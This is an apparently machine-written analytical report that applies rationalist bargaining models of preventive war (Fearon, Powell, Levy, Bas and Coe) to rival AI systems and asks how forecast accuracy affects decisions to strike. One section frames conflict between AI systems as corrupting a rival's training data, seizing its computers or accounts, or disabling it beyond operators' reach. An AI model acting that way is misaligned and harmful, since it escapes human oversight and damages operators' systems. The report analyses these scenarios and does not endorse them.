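# Accurate forecasts of power shifts and preventive war between AI systems

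## Preventive war and the bargaining explanation of conflict

Preventive war is an attack that one side makes now to avoid bargaining or fighting later from a weaker position. The side that expects to become relatively weaker is called the declining actor, and the side whose growth it fears is the rising actor. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that historians have found this logic in decisions for war over nearly three millennia. International relations scholars developed the theory for states, but any two parties that can hurt each other and have no one to enforce their agreements face the same question of whether to attack now. If two AI systems could read each other's present strength perfectly, would good forecasts of future strength still give one of them a reason to attack?

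### Why war is a puzzle

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would be better off reaching the same final division without a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle of the subject and argued that most familiar explanations of war fail to solve it. A good chance of winning does not by itself explain a war, because it gives a state reason to demand a lot but also gives its opponent reason to concede. The absence of a world government means that nothing stops states from using force, but it does not explain why they would choose such a destructive tool. Fearon asks whether clear-headed actors who suffer the losses of war themselves would ever fight. He therefore sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses, though he thinks both matter in practice.

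He illustrates the puzzle with two players who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player. Neither should accept less than $30, and both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than that. These splits form the bargaining range, which here runs from $30 to $70.

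Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses *d* for the fraction of the stake that fighting destroys. If *p* is A's chance of winning, A expects a fraction *p*(1 − *d*) of the stake from a war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With a $100 stake, *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, each side expects $30. Both sides do at least as well by settling as by fighting if A's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The width of this range is *d*, the fraction that war would destroy.

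A change in relative strength shifts this range without eliminating it. If A's chance of winning is 80 percent, A's share can run from $48 to $88. If A is certain to win, it can run from $60 to $100, so B may still get up to $40. According to Slantchev (2014), *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on the model, this is because a side that is sure to lose can still inflict losses on the winner, and the winner will give up something to avoid them. Slantchev also shows that peace is possible whatever the existing division. The minimum shares that the two sides will accept add up to less than the whole ($60 out of $100 in the example), so at most one side can prefer war to what it already holds, and the other gains by conceding enough to avoid war.

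Fearon's result assumes that both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, that neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and that the stake can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range that both sides prefer to war.

### How bargaining can still fail

Fearon finds two main explanations that survive this test: private information and commitment problems.

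Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other side does not. It can hide the bargaining range or make it seem not to exist. If A and B are each sure of winning, each expects $60 from war, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, that rational actors with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement between them must come from something only one of them knows. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength.

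In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of Fearon's cases, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates of victory add up to far more than one. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army, but it had no good way to correct the Russian view. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

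A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has private information. It occurs when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Suppose that A and B have even chances of winning today and agree that A will take $40 a year. If A's chance later rises to 80 percent, A can expect the equivalent of $48 from a war and will reopen the bargain. Both sides can foresee this when they make the deal, so B has to choose between fighting now and accepting worse bargains later. Its choice depends on the size of the shift, the cost of fighting and the weight it gives to the future, and a single-period model cannot determine it.

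Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne. He accepts that such stakes could lead to war in principle but doubts that they explain much, because rivals can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves. Powell goes further and denies that indivisible stakes are a separate explanation. If A and B draw lots for the whole $100 at the same odds that a war would give them, each expects $50 instead of the $30 expected from war, and the prize stays undivided. The loser of the draw may still refuse to hand over the prize, so the obstacle to agreement is a commitment problem.

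Powell and Slantchev both add that peace may also be expensive. If two rivals must keep spending to deter each other, and the total over the years exceeds what a war would destroy, there may be no peaceful split that both prefer to fighting. This too can happen when the rivals know everything about each other.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A side makes a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, and it wants the advantage of moving first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first wins nine times out of ten. Striking first is then worth $54 to either player, and no split gives both of them $54. There are still splits that both prefer to war, since the players cannot both go first,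 but neither can trust the other to keep to one. Fearon doubts that this often causes war on its own, since the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other disputes harder to settle.

A preventive attack requires neither an advantage from surprise nor an imminent threat. The danger may be years away, and it need not be an attack. In Fearon's account, the declining actor fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by what the attacker wants. A preemptor would rather avoid war but feels it has no choice, while a preventer wants war in the short term because it expects worse conditions later.

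Which side attacks first does not reliably show what motive led to a war. In Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A rising actor that expects a preventive strike might also consider preempting it, so one side's preventive motive can give the other a preemptive one. For reasons like these, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than a class of preventive wars. Most wars have several causes, and he can think of none for which the preventive motive was sufficient.

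### Does the rising or the declining side attack?

Power-transition theory, an older account of major wars, predicts that the rising side will attack. A.F.K. Organski proposed the theory and later developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They describe an international order that one state dominates and shapes to its own advantage. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state.

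Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that a narrowing power gap has a greater effect on the stronger state than on the challenger, though a rapid rise may also make the challenger more willing to fight. His later survey adds that even a limited shift that doesn't let the challenger overtake the stronger state can motivate preventive war if it carries the challenger across an important military threshold. He gives Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example.

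The bargaining model supports Levy here, at least for well-informed rivals. A rising actor can demand better terms with each year it waits, and if it is dissatisfied with what it holds today, its rival should prefer a concession to a war. The rising actor would therefore attack only if something prevented that concession. Private information could prevent it. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. Two actors that knew each other's present strength perfectly would have no use for such a demonstration. The declining actor would still have a reason to attack, because that reason never depended on misjudging present strength.

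### What one actor can know about another

Knowing a rival well can mean knowing its present strength and resolve, its future strength, or its future intentions. Britain had to judge all of these in Germany's case in the 1930s. Its leaders were preoccupied with the threat from the German air force. They also expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary, and Levy calls this expectation the critical factor behind appeasement. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was unsure of Hitler's intentions. He thought the annexation might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he was not prepared to say that it must be.

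Powell uses the same case to show that learning about a rival does not always ease a dispute. Britain went to war after it became more confident about what kind of adversary it faced, because it had concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy that adversary. Under the standard private-information account, greater certainty should have helped the two sides reach a deal.

Ending private information would settle only questions of present strength and resolve, which would let both sides locate today's bargaining range. Future strength may be unknown to everyone. A rising actor could open all its records to inspection and still not know how far it will rise. Even a shared and accurate forecast does not guarantee peace. In Fearon's version of preventive war, the two sides agree about their relative power, both now and later, and he says that war occurs partly because of this agreement.

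The war of 1904 shows the difference between knowing a rival's current strength and knowing how that strength will change. Russia misjudged the Japanese army, as Fearon describes. But Levy lists three Russian gains that Japan feared at the time: the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, a larger Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. Had Russian leaders known exactly how good the Japanese army was, they might have offered better terms, but Russia would still have been completing the railway.

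A rival's future intentions matter to a declining actor. Levy expects a stronger preventive motive where a state thinks its rival will use its new position to go to war or extract large concessions. But a rival's lack of aggression provides only limited reassurance. In Fearon's model, both sides fully understand each other's motives, those motives never change, and each side would like to avoid the costs of war. The stronger side still asks for more because it can get more. Fearon's example is the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990, where less competition among oil sellers would have meant higher prices whatever Saddam Hussein went on to want. To feel safe, the declining actor would have to know that its rival will pass up gains within its reach, which is much more than knowing that the rival does not seek conquest.

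### What "power" and "war" could mean between AI systems

Fearon, Powell and Levy wrote about states, so their terms need to be adapted to AI systems. Powell's general version of the model is useful here because he applies it to coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics as well as to wars between countries. In that version, going to war means using some form of power to lock in an expected share of what is at stake, while destroying part of it. Between AI systems, this could mean sabotaging a rival (for example, by corrupting its training data), seizing its computers or accounts, or disabling it altogether.

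Power would then be the chance of winning such a contest. Its sources would include compute (processors and the electricity to run them), access (the permissions and credentials a system holds, and the people willing to act on its behalf), and capability, such as skill at planning or at finding weaknesses in software. The model also assumes that no authority can enforce a bargain. Two AI systems may share an operator, or have operators who answer to the same courts, and that operator or those courts might be able to enforce one. The theory applies to such systems only as far as they can act beyond that authority's reach.

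Levy warns against treating power as a single quantity. Germany in 1914 worried most about the size of the Russian army by 1917, whereas Japan in 1941 worried about its own shortage of resources and American industry. Levy also distinguishes gradual growth from sudden jumps, such as those that follow an arms sale or a technological breakthrough. AI systems could show both patterns, since compute could build up over months and a new model could replace an old one in a day.

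If power has several sources, two rivals may each believe they are declining. Levy suggested in 1987 that something like this happened before Pearl Harbor, when Japan may have feared losing its regional lead and the United States its global one. One AI system might gain compute while its rival gains access. Both could forecast these changes correctly and still disagree about which of them was rising, unless they also knew how much compute and access would each matter in a fight.

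## Why fully informed rivals can still fight when power shifts

Suppose two rivals both know which of them is rising, by how much and how soon, and what a war would destroy. Fearon modeled this case for states, and Powell later restated the model in a simpler form. The model shows that the declining rival may still attack, and how large the power shift must be for it to do so.

### The model step by step

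Two actors divide a pie of size 1 in each of infinitely many periods. The pie stands for whatever they are competing over, which in Powell's version is territory. In each period, the declining actor either attacks or proposes a division, and the rising actor either accepts the proposal or goes to war. There can be at most one war. The winner takes every pie from then on, the loser gets nothing, and the damage from the war shrinks each of those pies by a fraction *d*.

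In the first period, the rising actor would win a war with probability *p*. From the second period onwards, that probability stays at *p* + *D*, where *D* is the power shift.

Both actors value later pies less than the current one. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a whole pie that arrives next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient actor. A whole pie in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) pies today, or 20 pies if *δ* is 0.95.

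With *p* = 0.3, *D* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, if the declining actor fights in the first period, it wins with probability 0.7 and then has 0.8 of each pie. On average it gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period.

If the declining actor keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie in the first period. A reasonably patient rising actor would accept nothing for that period because its position is about to improve. From the second period on, the rising actor can expect (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period from a war, and it will refuse anything less. That leaves the declining actor with at most 0.52 per period.

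Peace therefore pays the declining actor 0.44 more than war in the first period and 0.04 less in every period after that. The small recurring loss outweighs the large single gain if the later periods together count for more than eleven pies, which happens when *δ* exceeds 11/12, or about 0.917. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 9 percent per period. The totals for three levels of patience, in pies, are:

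| Discount factor | Value of the whole future | Declining actor's payoff from war now | Its best payoff from peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.60 | 5.68 | Peace |
| 0.95 | 20 | 11.20 | 10.88 | War |
| 0.99 | 100 | 56.00 | 52.48 | War |

In general, the declining actor prefers war when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) > 1 + *δ*[1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)]/(1 − *δ*).

On the left is its payoff from fighting now. On the right is the whole of the first pie plus whatever the rising actor will leave it afterwards. As *δ* approaches 1, the first pie becomes a negligible part of the total, and the comparison reduces to

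*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Patient actors therefore fight if *D* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 0.2, this threshold is 0.25, so a shift of 0.3 would lead them to fight. After a shift of 0.2, the declining actor would still keep 0.6 of each pie, which is more than the 0.56 it could get from war, so it never fights, however patient it is.

The threshold rises quickly as war destroys more of the pie. It is 0.11 if war destroys a tenth and 0.67 if war destroys four tenths. If war destroys half or more, the threshold is at least 1, and no shift is large enough to exceed it because an actor's chance of winning can't rise by more than 1.

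The starting balance, *p*, affects the threshold for less patient actors but not for very patient ones. If the rising actor starts with a 0.1 chance of winning and gains the same 0.3, the declining actor fights once *δ* exceeds 0.875. A declining actor that is further ahead gives up less in the first period by going to war, so it needs less patience to prefer war.

### Why the rising actor cannot promise more

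Both sides in this example would do better with a lasting split than with war. From a war in the first period, the declining actor could expect 0.56 and the rising actor 0.24. If the rising actor instead took 0.4 of every pie, the declining actor would get 0.6 and both would be better off. But the rising actor could get 0.48 by fighting after the shift, so the declining actor would not believe a promise to stop at 0.4.

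Before the shift, both sides prefer peace to war if the rising actor's share is between 0.24 and 0.44. After the shift, its share has to be between 0.48 and 0.68. These ranges don't overlap, so any division the declining actor accepts today will be unacceptable to the rising actor tomorrow. With a power shift of 0.2, the later range would run from 0.40 to 0.60, and the two sides could settle on a share of 0.42 both before and after the shift. The bargaining range has width *d*, and a power shift of size *D* moves it by *D*(1 − *d*). Patient actors fight when the range moves by more than *d*.

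The rising actor could try to make its concessions in advance, since a concession already made needs no promise, but it can hand over only what exists today. With *δ* at 0.95, receiving the whole first pie still leaves the declining actor 0.32 of a pie short of what it could get from war. With *δ* at 0.99, the shortfall is 3.52 pies. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a survey of this work, Powell notes that access to capital markets or help from third parties can ease the problem, because either would let the rising actor offer more than today's pie. A loan works only if the lender can make the rising actor repay it once it is strong, though. A promise that the rising actor could not break later would serve the same purpose without a lender.

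### Powell's general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, describes the problem in terms of what each side could lock in by using force, whatever the other side did. Call the rising actor 1 and the declining actor 2. *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the total payoffs they can guarantee themselves at time *t*, and *B* is the value of all present and future pies. Bargaining breaks down if

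*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how much the rising actor's guaranteed payoff grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by force. Peace fails when the shift in power over one period is larger than what the two sides together would save by avoiding a fight.

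In the example with *δ* at 0.95, the rising actor can lock in 4.8 pies today or 9.6 next period. The 9.6 pies are worth 9.12 today, so the shift is 9.12 − 4.8 = 4.32. The actors fight because this is larger than the surplus, which is 20 − 4.8 − 11.2 = 4. With *δ* at 0.90, they do not fight because the shift is 1.92, which is smaller than the surplus of 2.

Powell also rearranges the condition as *M*₂(*t*) + *δM*₁(*t* + 1) > *B*. At a discount factor of 0.95, the declining actor can secure 11.2 pies by acting today, and the rising actor can secure the equivalent of 9.12 by acting tomorrow. These add up to 20.32 pies, but there are only 20 to divide, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

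Powell proves that if every course of play without waste passes through a point like this, then every equilibrium involves waste. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. Other models of conflict, by contrast, often have one equilibrium with fighting and another without, which leaves open why the actors would end up fighting. Powell's condition is sufficient for conflict but not necessary, so conflict can still occur when it fails. The condition can never hold between rivals whose situation stays the same from period to period, because then there is no shift on the left side.

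The actor that strikes need not be in long-term decline. One of Powell's cases comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who model coups in a country where a poor majority governs and a rich elite can overthrow it. During a slump, the elite loses little by staging a coup. The majority can try to buy it off with low taxes, but taxes cannot go below zero, and one period without them is not enough. The elite foresees that good times will probably return soon, ending the threat of a coup and letting the majority raise taxes again, so it acts during the slump.

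Fearon's later model of civil war has the same structure. Rebels face a government that is temporarily weak and will probably be strong again next period, so they fight before it recovers. In both models, the two sides know how likely power is to shift but not whether it will, and neither has information the other lacks.

### What the two sides know

In the worked example, both actors know *p*, *D*, *d*, *δ* and the date of the shift, and each knows that the other knows them. Two AI systems with perfect forecasts of each other's growth would be in the same position, and the declining one would attack if the shift were above the threshold.

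In a single round of bargaining, two fully informed rivals can always do better by settling than by fighting. This no longer holds when power will shift, because a settlement would have to give the declining actor more than everything there is to divide in one period, and the rest depends on the rising actor's later decisions.

Powell turned to models without private information partly because of civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Private information could explain how such a war starts, but it is hard to believe that the two sides are still learning much about each other's strength after a decade of fighting. Fearon makes this point about Sri Lanka, where he doubts that either side had private reasons to be more optimistic than the other. But Powell calls the turn towards commitment problems a research "bet" based on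 limited evidence, and he points out that private information produces long delays in some models. He also thinks that uncertainty can explain the early fighting in a war while a commitment problem explains why it continues.

### Slow shifts that add up

Powell doubts whether real shifts are large enough to meet his condition. Differences in economic growth between states look too small to him, although he grants that realistic values are extremely hard to determine for such a simple model. He finds sudden shifts easier to identify in legislatures, where a party that loses its majority also loses the powers that came with it. In his later survey, he adds that rivals can respond to an economic shock by moving resources from consumption into arms, which would reduce the shock's effect on the balance of power.

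Krainin (2015) weakens the objection about size by deriving a sufficient condition for preventive war, which implies that relatively slow shifts can cause war if they persist. He presents this as a link between bargaining models and power-transition theory, which had always dealt with changes that take decades.

A slower version of the earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose the rising actor's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten equal steps of 0.05, with *d* still at 0.2 and *δ* at 0.99. Each step is only a fifth of the strike threshold of 0.25. Powell's condition, which compares one period with the next, never holds, because each step is worth at most 4 pies and the surplus is 20. But the declining actor can expect 56 pies if it fights at the start. If it stays at peace throughout, it gets at most ten full pies during the shift and 0.36 of each pie afterwards, which comes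 to about 42. Waiting one period and then fighting would give it at most 52.5, so it attacks immediately.

Each step is small, but the declining actor compares war today with its position after all ten. At each step, the rising actor would need to compensate it for all the decline still to come, using only the current pie. A declining actor that could forecast the whole path would therefore see a strong reason to fight, while one that looked just one period ahead would see little.

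Krainin's other main implication is that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the original jump from 0.3 to 0.6 will happen in the tenth period and both sides know it. The declining actor gains nothing by attacking in the first period, since its chance of winning will be just as good in the ninth and it can receive its share in peace until then. Peace between two well-informed rivals is therefore weak evidence that they have agreed on terms that will last, because one of them may be waiting for the last good moment to attack.

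### First-strike advantages as a power shift

An advantage from striking first looks like a separate cause of war, but Powell shows that it works in the same way. Suppose that actor 1 wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks and *p* − *f* if its rival attacks first. The difference, 2*f*, is the size of the first-strike advantage. Actor 1 will live with a share *x* only if *x* is at least (*p* + *f*)(1 − *d*), and actor 2 will do so only if 1 − *x* is at least (1 − *p* + *f*)(1 − *d*). No share meets both requirements if

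2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

This is the earlier result with 2*f* in place of *D*. An actor that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its own prospects in a war drop from those of the attacker to those of the side attacked. Power has shifted because one side gave up the chance to strike first, even though neither has built a weapon or gained an ally.

When *d* is 0.2 and the odds are otherwise even, the side that strikes first reaches this threshold if it wins 62.5 percent of the time. If war destroys 40 percent of the stake, as in the $100 example, the threshold rises to about 83 percent, which is still below the gunslingers' nine wins out of ten.

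A power shift caused by growth favours one side and may take years, whereas a first-strike advantage threatens both sides at once and can pass between them from one moment to the next. A peaceful settlement has to leave both sides unwilling to strike first.

The effects of a power shift and a first-strike advantage add up. If the declining actor can strike first today and the rising actor will be able to strike first later, patient actors fight when (*D* + 2*f*)(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. In the example above, growth of 0.2 alone was safe. Suppose that striking first also raises the attacker's chance of winning by three percentage points and lowers the victim's by three, for a first-strike advantage of 0.06. The total is then 0.26, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so the declining actor attacks. A small first-strike advantage can therefore lead to war when a power shift is already close to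 the threshold.

### Why a large, rapid shift may not be enough

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account explains how wars start but not how they end. In the models above, war eliminates one side. But of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory. If the commitment problem behind one of those wars was still there when the two sides made peace, it is unclear in what sense it caused the war.

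This model replaces the single decisive war with a series of battles. Before each battle, the two sides can agree on how to divide everything they own, but either can still attack. If both fight, either may collapse. If only one attacks, the other bears the whole risk of collapse in that battle, so a surprise attack brings a large and immediate advantage.

In the main numerical example, each side starts with 30 units of resources, and the prize is worth 12. Every battle costs each side 1 unit and carries an 18 percent chance that one of them collapses. The two sides fight in each of the first twelve periods and make peace in the thirteenth if both have survived. Peace is impossible in the twelfth period but possible in the thirteenth, even though the advantage of surprise is the same in every period.

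The difference is how long the fighting would last after a surprise attack. If one side attacked in the twelfth period, the two would make peace one period later, so the attacker would risk only one battle for a chance to take everything. After an attack in the thirteenth, they could not make peace until the twentieth, and the prospect of that much fighting is enough to deter an attack. A threat to fight until one side was exhausted would have made peace possible from the sixth period, but neither side would believe it, because both know they would settle as soon as they could.

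Both sides do badly even if they reach the settlement. By then, they have together burned 24 units of resources over a prize worth 12. Dividing the prize equally leaves each with 24 units, but either could have kept 30 by giving up the whole prize at the start. Most such wars would end before the settlement, because with an 18 percent chance of collapse in each battle, both sides survive all twelve only about 9 percent of the time.

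Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift in power, measured in purely military terms, is not sufficient for war. The same military advantage can lead to war or to peace, depending on how destructive a war would be. This is consistent with Powell's proof, because his condition measures power by the payoffs each side can guarantee itself, and those payoffs depend partly on how long and how hard the victim of an attack would fight back. In the first five periods of Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example, a version of Powell's condition holds, and even a believable threat to fight to exhaustion could not keep the peace.

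They argue that the result extends to other kinds of power shift because the mechanism is the same. Part of the result carries over easily. If the rising actor in the first example could credibly threaten to make a war destroy 0.3 of the pie instead of 0.2, the strike threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.43, and a shift of 0.3 would no longer provoke an attack. It is less clear that fighting would end a war over long-term growth, because battles in their model use up the resources that make a surprise attack worthwhile, whereas two rivals can both become poorer while one continues to rise.

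## How forecast accuracy changes the decision to strike

In the models so far, both sides know how large the power shift will be and usually when it will come. Real rivals have to estimate both. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) adds this uncertainty to the theory of war between states and finds that it makes peace more likely than the older models suggest.

### Estimating a shift instead of knowing it

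In Bas and Schub's model, states estimate future power shifts from their own and their adversary's past and present capabilities. They know these estimates are uncertain and revise them as evidence arrives. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but models that assume states know the coming shifts predict too many wars. Bas and Schub report that data on wars between states support this.

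They conclude that in a window of opportunity, when the balance suddenly favours one side, that side should attack if it knows its advantage will disappear. But if it has to judge the future from what it has seen so far, it may take the sudden gain partly as evidence of lasting strength. Suppose A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 and war destroys a fifth of the stake, so that a patient actor strikes only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.25. If A knows that it will lose the whole gain, it expects a fall of 0.3 and attacks. If it expects to keep half of the gain, the fall is only 0.15 and A prefers peace. A attacks only if it expects to keep less than a sixth of the gain.

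Not knowing the size of a shift doesn't always favour peace, though. An actor that cares about its average payoff will attack if the average shift it expects is above the strike threshold, even though the actual shift might turn out to be small.

### Two cases with different averages

The following example is original to this report. One power shift will occur, which neither side chooses, and the declining actor decides once whether to strike. Both sides are very patient, *d* is 0.2, and the strike threshold is 0.25. The shift will be either large (0.4) or small (0.1). The declining actor's payoff from peace falls linearly as the shift grows, so it strikes if the average shift it expects is above 0.25. This happens when it thinks the large shift is more likely than the small one.

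In case A, the large shift has a probability of 0.3. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, so without a forecast the declining actor never strikes. In case B, the large shift has a probability of 0.7 and the average is 0.31, so without a forecast the declining actor always strikes.

Now give the declining actor a forecast that labels the coming shift "large" or "small" and is right with probability *q* in either event. In case A, after the label "large", the probability that the shift really is large is

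0.3*q* / [0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*)].

This is above one half only if *q* is above 0.7. A less accurate forecast produces so many false alarms that the declining actor does best to ignore it. Once *q* passes 0.7, the declining actor strikes whenever the label is "large". At *q* = 0.8, it strikes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. In case B, the same accuracy is enough for the declining actor to hold back when the label is "small".

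| Forecast accuracy (*q*) | Case A: frequency of strikes | Case A: share of strikes against slow risers | Case B: frequency of strikes | Case B: share of strikes against slow risers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no forecast) | 0 | – | 1.00 | 30% |
| Just above 0.7 | 0.42 | 50% | 0.58 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 37% | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 21% | 0.66 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |

Better forecasting therefore raises the risk of war when the average expected shift is too small to provoke a strike (case A) and lowers it when the average is large enough to provoke one (case B). Neither change is steady. As accuracy improves, the frequency of strikes in case A jumps from 0 to 0.42, then falls as false alarms become rarer. In case B, it drops from 1 to 0.58, then rises because the forecast misses fewer large shifts. With a perfect forecast, the declining actor strikes exactly as often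 as the shift exceeds the threshold.

Case A fits the claim that models with known shifts overpredict war, but case B does not. Powell doubts that economic growth produces large enough shifts in power between states, which suggests that case A is more common among states. Two AI systems could be in either case, depending on how quickly and how unevenly they grow.

The declining actor gains from any forecast accurate enough to use, even when the two sides together lose. In this example, it gains 0.12 of the pie in each period by striking a fast riser and loses the same amount by striking a slow one. At *q* = 0.8 in case A, the forecast gives the declining actor an average gain of 0.012 per period. But the resulting wars destroy an average of 0.076 of the pie, and the rising actor loses 0.088. The declining actor would still want the forecast and would want to improve it.

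The declining actor's belief about the forecast's accuracy also matters. If the true accuracy in case A is 0.6 but the actor thinks it is 0.9, it strikes 46 percent of the time, 61 percent of its strikes hit slow risers, and it does worse than it would have without the forecast.

### What waiting is worth

The illustration allows only one decision, but a declining actor can often wait and see. In an account of Schub's later work on leadership changes, PRI (2021), the American public radio network, explains why waiting is attractive. Suppose a neighbouring country will soon have a new leader whose preferences nobody knows. If you keep the peace, you can still fight if the leader proves hostile, using the weapons you bought in the meantime, and if the leader proves peaceful, you have avoided a war and can spend less on arms.

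In that example the weapons maintain the balance of power, so waiting does not make a later war harder to win, but during a power shift it does. Suppose that in case B the declining actor can wait briefly and learn which type of riser it faces, by which time a fast riser will have gained 0.05 and a slow riser nothing. If the riser is fast, the declining actor strikes at worse odds than before, which costs it 0.04 of the pie per period. If the riser is slow, the declining actor avoids a war it would have regretted, which is worth 0.12. The expected cost of waiting is 0.028 and the expected benefit is 0.036, so it waits. The frequency of strikes falls from 1 to 0.70.

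An accurate forecast removes most of the benefit of waiting. If a forecast with an accuracy of 0.9 has already labelled the shift "large", there is about a 95 percent chance that the rival is rising fast. By waiting, the declining actor then loses 0.038 on average and gains only about 0.005, so it strikes immediately. Accurate early forecasts can therefore lead to a strike that would otherwise have depended on what the rival did next.

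New evidence can also cause a war that would not otherwise happen. In case A, the declining actor is at first willing to accept the average shift. If it then sees its rival gain 0.05 and learns that another 0.35 is coming, it attacks. Like forecasting, revising estimates makes war less likely in case B and more likely in case A.

### When nobody knows the date

A declining actor may know how large a shift will be without knowing when it will happen. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that may each acquire a new military technology. Chance determines whether either gets it in each period, and the balance of power depends on which of them has it. The states can't predict the outcome, so they decide based on the shifts they expect. They may launch a preventive war against a shift that would never have come, or stay at peace before one that does. Bas and Coe find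 that when one side already has the technology, war is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and lasting.

Whether the declining actor attacks can depend on whether it knows when the shift will come. With the previous section's values of *p* = 0.3, *D* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.99, it attacks if it knows that the shift will come next period. Now suppose it knows only that the shift has the same probability *λ* of arriving in each period until it happens. Waiting one period still gains the declining actor 0.44 of a pie, but if the shift arrives, the loss of 0.04 in every later period adds up to 3.96 pies. It therefore waits if 3.96*λ* is less than 0.44, which means *λ* is below one in nine. Since it faces the same choice each period, it never attacks if *λ* is below that threshold.

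If *λ* is 0.05, the shift takes twenty periods to arrive on average, and without a forecast the declining actor never attacks. With an accurate forecast of only the date, it would keep the peace until the last period before the shift, then attack. If *λ* is above one in nine, the declining actor attacks at once without a forecast and in the last period before the shift with one, so the forecast only postpones the war.

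Bas and Coe see something like this in the end of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note that included "drop one on Stalin", but he did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb three years later. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral qualms about it. Bas and Coe argue that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb, and they find some evidence for this. If they are right, a better forecast would have strengthened the case for an attack.

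But preventive war can still happen when the date of a power shift is unpredictable. Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand could not predict where European ships would land with muskets to trade. Tribes that got muskets first tried to destroy or enslave those without them, which Bas and Coe interpret as preventive war. Their model also allows later shifts to favour either side, which makes immediate war more likely if the two sides expect to fight later anyway. These rivals may fear a future war as well as the worse peace that Fearon's declining actor feared.

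### Lead time

A forecast affects the decision only if it arrives early enough. If the whole shift will be 0.4 and the strike threshold is 0.25, the forecast must arrive before the rising actor has gained 0.15. After that, the remaining decline is below the threshold, and a patient declining actor prefers accepting it to striking, even if it is certain.

Early forecasts are usually less accurate, since more can happen before the predicted date, so the declining actor may have to either act on an unreliable forecast or wait for a better one. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a state that watches another's nuclear programme and sees its progress imperfectly. If the two states reach no deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines both when the programme advances and when the observer finds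 out. The other state may therefore get the bomb before the observer expects it, suspected progress may cause a crisis, or the observer may attack a programme that was further from success than it seemed.

More warning also gives the two sides more time to bargain, but this can prevent war only if they arrange something that still holds after the shift, such as a guarantee from a third party. As in Krainin's delayed wars, the declining actor can accept every concession the rising actor makes and still attack just before the shift. Similarly, Bas and Coe (2012) explain that handing over territory or other sources of power changes the starting balance of power but not the shift itself, so the declining actor will ask for more.

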